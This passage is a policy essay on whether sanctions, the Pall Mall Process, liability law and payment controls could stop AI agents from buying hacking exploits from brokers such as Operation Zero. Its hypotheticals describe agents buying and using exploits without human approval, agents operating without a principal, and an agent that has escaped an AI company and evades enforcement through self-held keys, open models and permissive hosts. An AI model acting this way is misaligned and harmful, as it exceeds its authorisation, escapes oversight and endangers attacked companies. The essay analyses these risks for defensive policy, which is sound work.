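The Treasury alleges that Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. It is less clear what that user did with them. SecurityWeek reports that Operation Zero's customers have used its exploits in ransomware attacks. Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026) mentions ransomware only as something exploit buyers do in general, so the eight stolen exploits may not have been involved. Decipher also quotes the Treasury as saying that Operation Zero advertised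 a policy of selling only to customers outside NATO countries, a kind of buyer vetting that would not protect an American company.

Williams sold exploits for about three years before he was punished, and a prison sentence can't bring back the copies. Prosecutors could reach him because he worked for an American company and had property to seize. Zelenyuk's firm is in St Petersburg, beyond the reach of American police, and the Treasury did not publicly name the unauthorised user. An AI agent that bought from Operation Zero would be in the same position as that user, at the end of the chain where enforcement achieved least.

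The sentence may still reduce what agents can buy, because it can deter the human supplier even if the eventual buyer is not a person. An employee thinking of stealing exploits now has a vivid example of the risk, and if fewer employees steal, brokers like Operation Zero will have fewer good exploits to resell.

### Sanctions on a purchase by an agent

After a designation like Operation Zero's, Americans and American companies generally may not deal with the sanctioned party. According to Baker McKenzie, the ban also covers any business in which sanctioned parties together own 50% or more. The Treasury can impose civil penalties even on violators who did not know they were breaking the ban, and the maximum is at least twice the value of the deal. If an American security firm's AI agent bought an $80,000 exploit from Operation Zero, the firm could face a penalty of $160,000 or more even if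 nobody there had approved the purchase.

Sanctions therefore suit the honest firm's agent much better than criminal law does. They give the firm a reason to check payments before sending them, and its software can compare each recipient with the published list. The list doesn't help with an anonymous forum seller, who isn't on it under a real name or a known wallet address. It may not help with a new company either, such as the one Zelenyuk set up in the United Arab Emirates, until somebody works out who owns it.

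A criminal's agent would probably ignore the list, because the criminal already risks prison for hacking and is unlikely to worry about a fine. An agent with no principal can't be fined, so the ban would work only through companies that handle its money.

Could the Treasury put the agent itself on the list? It tried something similar in 2022, when it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. The service ran partly on smart contracts that nobody could change or switch off. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by blocking these contracts, which were not property because nobody could own or control them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

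An agent without a principal is a better legal target than those contracts, because it needs a computer that somebody owns and money that somebody can seize. American prosecutors can sue property directly, without first convicting its owner. They did this in 2020 in *United States v. Approximately 69,370 Bitcoin*, over coins linked to the darknet market Silk Road, but an unnamed hacker agreed to surrender them. If an agent holds its own keys and will not cooperate, prosecutors may win the case and still be unable to collect.

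### The Pall Mall Process

Governments have also tried voluntary rules. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to address what they call commercial cyber intrusion capabilities, which include spyware, exploits and hacking for hire. At a conference in April 2025, the process produced a code of practice for governments. Twenty-one countries signed it there, according to Just Security's *One Step Forward*, and the total later reached 27.

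*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), published by the UK government, contains several practices that would matter if an agent were the buyer. It says export licences should name a specific end user and a lawful purpose, and governments should define which bodies in their territory may buy, hold or sell hacking tools. Governments should also look into "Know Your Customer" rules for companies that sell to them, and keep a record of who authorised each official use. The record of authorisation comes closest to requiring a human decision, but it covers only use by governments and does not say that the person who authorises the use must also have approved the purchase.

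The code predicts that AI will make intrusion tools more available and harder to monitor, but sets no rule for buyers that are AI agents. It's also non-binding, and many of its practices commit governments only to "exploring opportunities", so a government could explore customer checks without requiring any.

Guidelines for companies followed on 11 November 2026. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that under them, sellers should vet customers, build in safeguards against misuse, and stop sales and support when there is a credible risk of serious misuse. Companies that ignore the guidelines face no penalty. Governments, which buy the tools and license their export, are supposed to press companies to comply.

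*Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) adds that companies should continuously monitor who can use what they have sold. This would be more useful against agents than a pre-sale check, since a vetted firm may later hand its account to an agent. Monitoring is practical for a hacking product that runs on the seller's servers, but not for an exploit the customer has already downloaded.

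Access Now, a digital rights group, wanted mandatory "kill switches" that would let a seller disable a tool after delivery. A kill switch could stop an agent from using a tool it should not have been sold. But a capable agent that received the source code might find and remove the switch, so sellers would have to keep an essential part of the tool on their own computers.

Support has been patchy. Representatives of 43 countries attended the November conference, but only 14 governments endorsed the guidelines, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan, so at least 13 of the code's 27 supporters did not. Russia, China, Israel and the United Arab Emirates were not on the code's list of supporters in April 2025. Of these, the Emirates matter most to this market because Crowdfense and one of Zelenyuk's companies are based there. According to Martin, some earlier participants also complained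 that Britain and France were restricting other countries' access while promoting their own spyware industries.

Nobody can yet measure what the promises have achieved. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Starks that countries are acting at home but that there is no clear way to track what they do. Roberts and colleagues regard the secrecy of brokers and resellers as a gap in current policy. Few brokers could afford to lose their government customers, so governments could narrow that gap without a new agreement by refusing to buy from any company that won't disclose, in confidence, who approved its other sales.

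### Who pays for what an agent does

Even if a court can't punish an AI agent, it can still make a person or company compensate the agent's victims. Companies have had little success blaming their software. In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

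California has put a similar principle into law. Since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A victim must usually still show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm.

An old American test for carelessness suits the honest security firm quite well. In 1947, the judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if they skip a precaution when:

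B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose having a manager approve each payment to a new supplier would cost the firm $5,000 a year. Without that rule, there is a 1% chance each year that its agent buys an exploit and does $2 million of damage to an outside company. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, which is more than the rule would cost, so a firm without it would be negligent. Courts don't usually calculate so precisely, but purchases by agents are becoming easier to foresee with each incident that AI companies disclose.

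The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and victims have to prove that a defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. But only individuals can claim under it, so a company whose network an agent broke into would have to rely on other law.

Several American proposals would put more of the cost on AI developers. The most relevant is the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives released as a discussion draft on 2 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026),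 companies would face civil penalties for violations, and states could adopt stronger rules.

Buying an exploit probably isn't an action against a third party, but using it on one is. If the security firm's agent bought a firewall exploit and used it on the wrong company, that company could have a claim against the model's developer. The criminal's agent is a harder case. The criminal intended the attack but the developer didn't, so the developer's liability would depend on whose intention the final law refers to. If it means the user's, the clause would not cover the most dangerous customers. The developer could have to pay for every crime a customer commits with its model, including ones it took reasonable care to prevent, if the law means the developer's intention.

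The draft is not law, and most of it would take effect only 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most provisions would not apply until July 2028. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem, although the government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a dangerous model.

Other proposals address narrower difficulties. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a model state law under which victims of catastrophic harm from the most advanced models would not have to prove negligence, a defect or "absence of human control". That would help if an agent had escaped its operator's control and nobody could prove when. But a single purchase, or a break-in at one company,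 would rarely count as a catastrophe.

A victim may also find that the developer is bankrupt or in another country. Under the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, a company that deploys an AI system could then be liable in the developer's place, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. This would give businesses that run foreign open-weight models a reason to supervise them. It would achieve little against a criminal who deploys one, since the criminal is no easier to sue than the developer.

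### How much regulation can do as a gate

The best argument against relying on regulation is that an agent needs only one of many sellers to agree. If 20 sellers have a suitable exploit, and the law makes each 90% likely to refuse, the agent still has about an 88% chance of finding one that will sell (1 − 0.9²⁰), assuming the sellers decide independently. In practice, the sellers who refuse will mostly be the lawful ones, leaving those in countries that don't extradite hackers or on anonymous forums.

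Regulation also creates a burden that falls mainly on honest people. Researchers have had to ask lawyers whether they may share a flaw, while criminals have ignored the rules and kept trading exploits. AI increases this burden because defenders now have many more flaws to fix and need to exchange technical details quickly. A rule that slowed them by a week could do more harm than an AI agent occasionally buying an exploit.

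But an agent needs more than a willing seller. It may also have to store money, pay for a model and rent a computer, and each of these can involve a lawful company. If it needed three such companies and each had a 30% chance of stopping it, it would get through about 34% of the time (0.7³). A law that strengthens controls at wallet providers and card networks, or customer checks at AI companies, can therefore reduce purchases even from sellers that no police force can reach.

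This argument is weaker for an agent that holds its own keys, runs an open model and rents a computer from a company that ignores complaints. The 30% would then be close to zero at every step. Criminals are the most likely to set up an agent this way. An agent that has escaped from an AI company may have to start with whatever accounts it can get, which would give lawful suppliers a better chance of stopping it early.

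Regulation is most promising for the honest firm's agent, because the firm has an address, money to lose and no wish to break the law. Requiring such firms to record who approved each purchase of hacking tools would cost them little and would not restrict what researchers may share. The records would also give investigators a starting point when an exploit turned up in an attack. For the other two kinds of agent, governments would do better to focus on the companies that supply those agents with money, models and computers than to seek further promises from exploit brokers.
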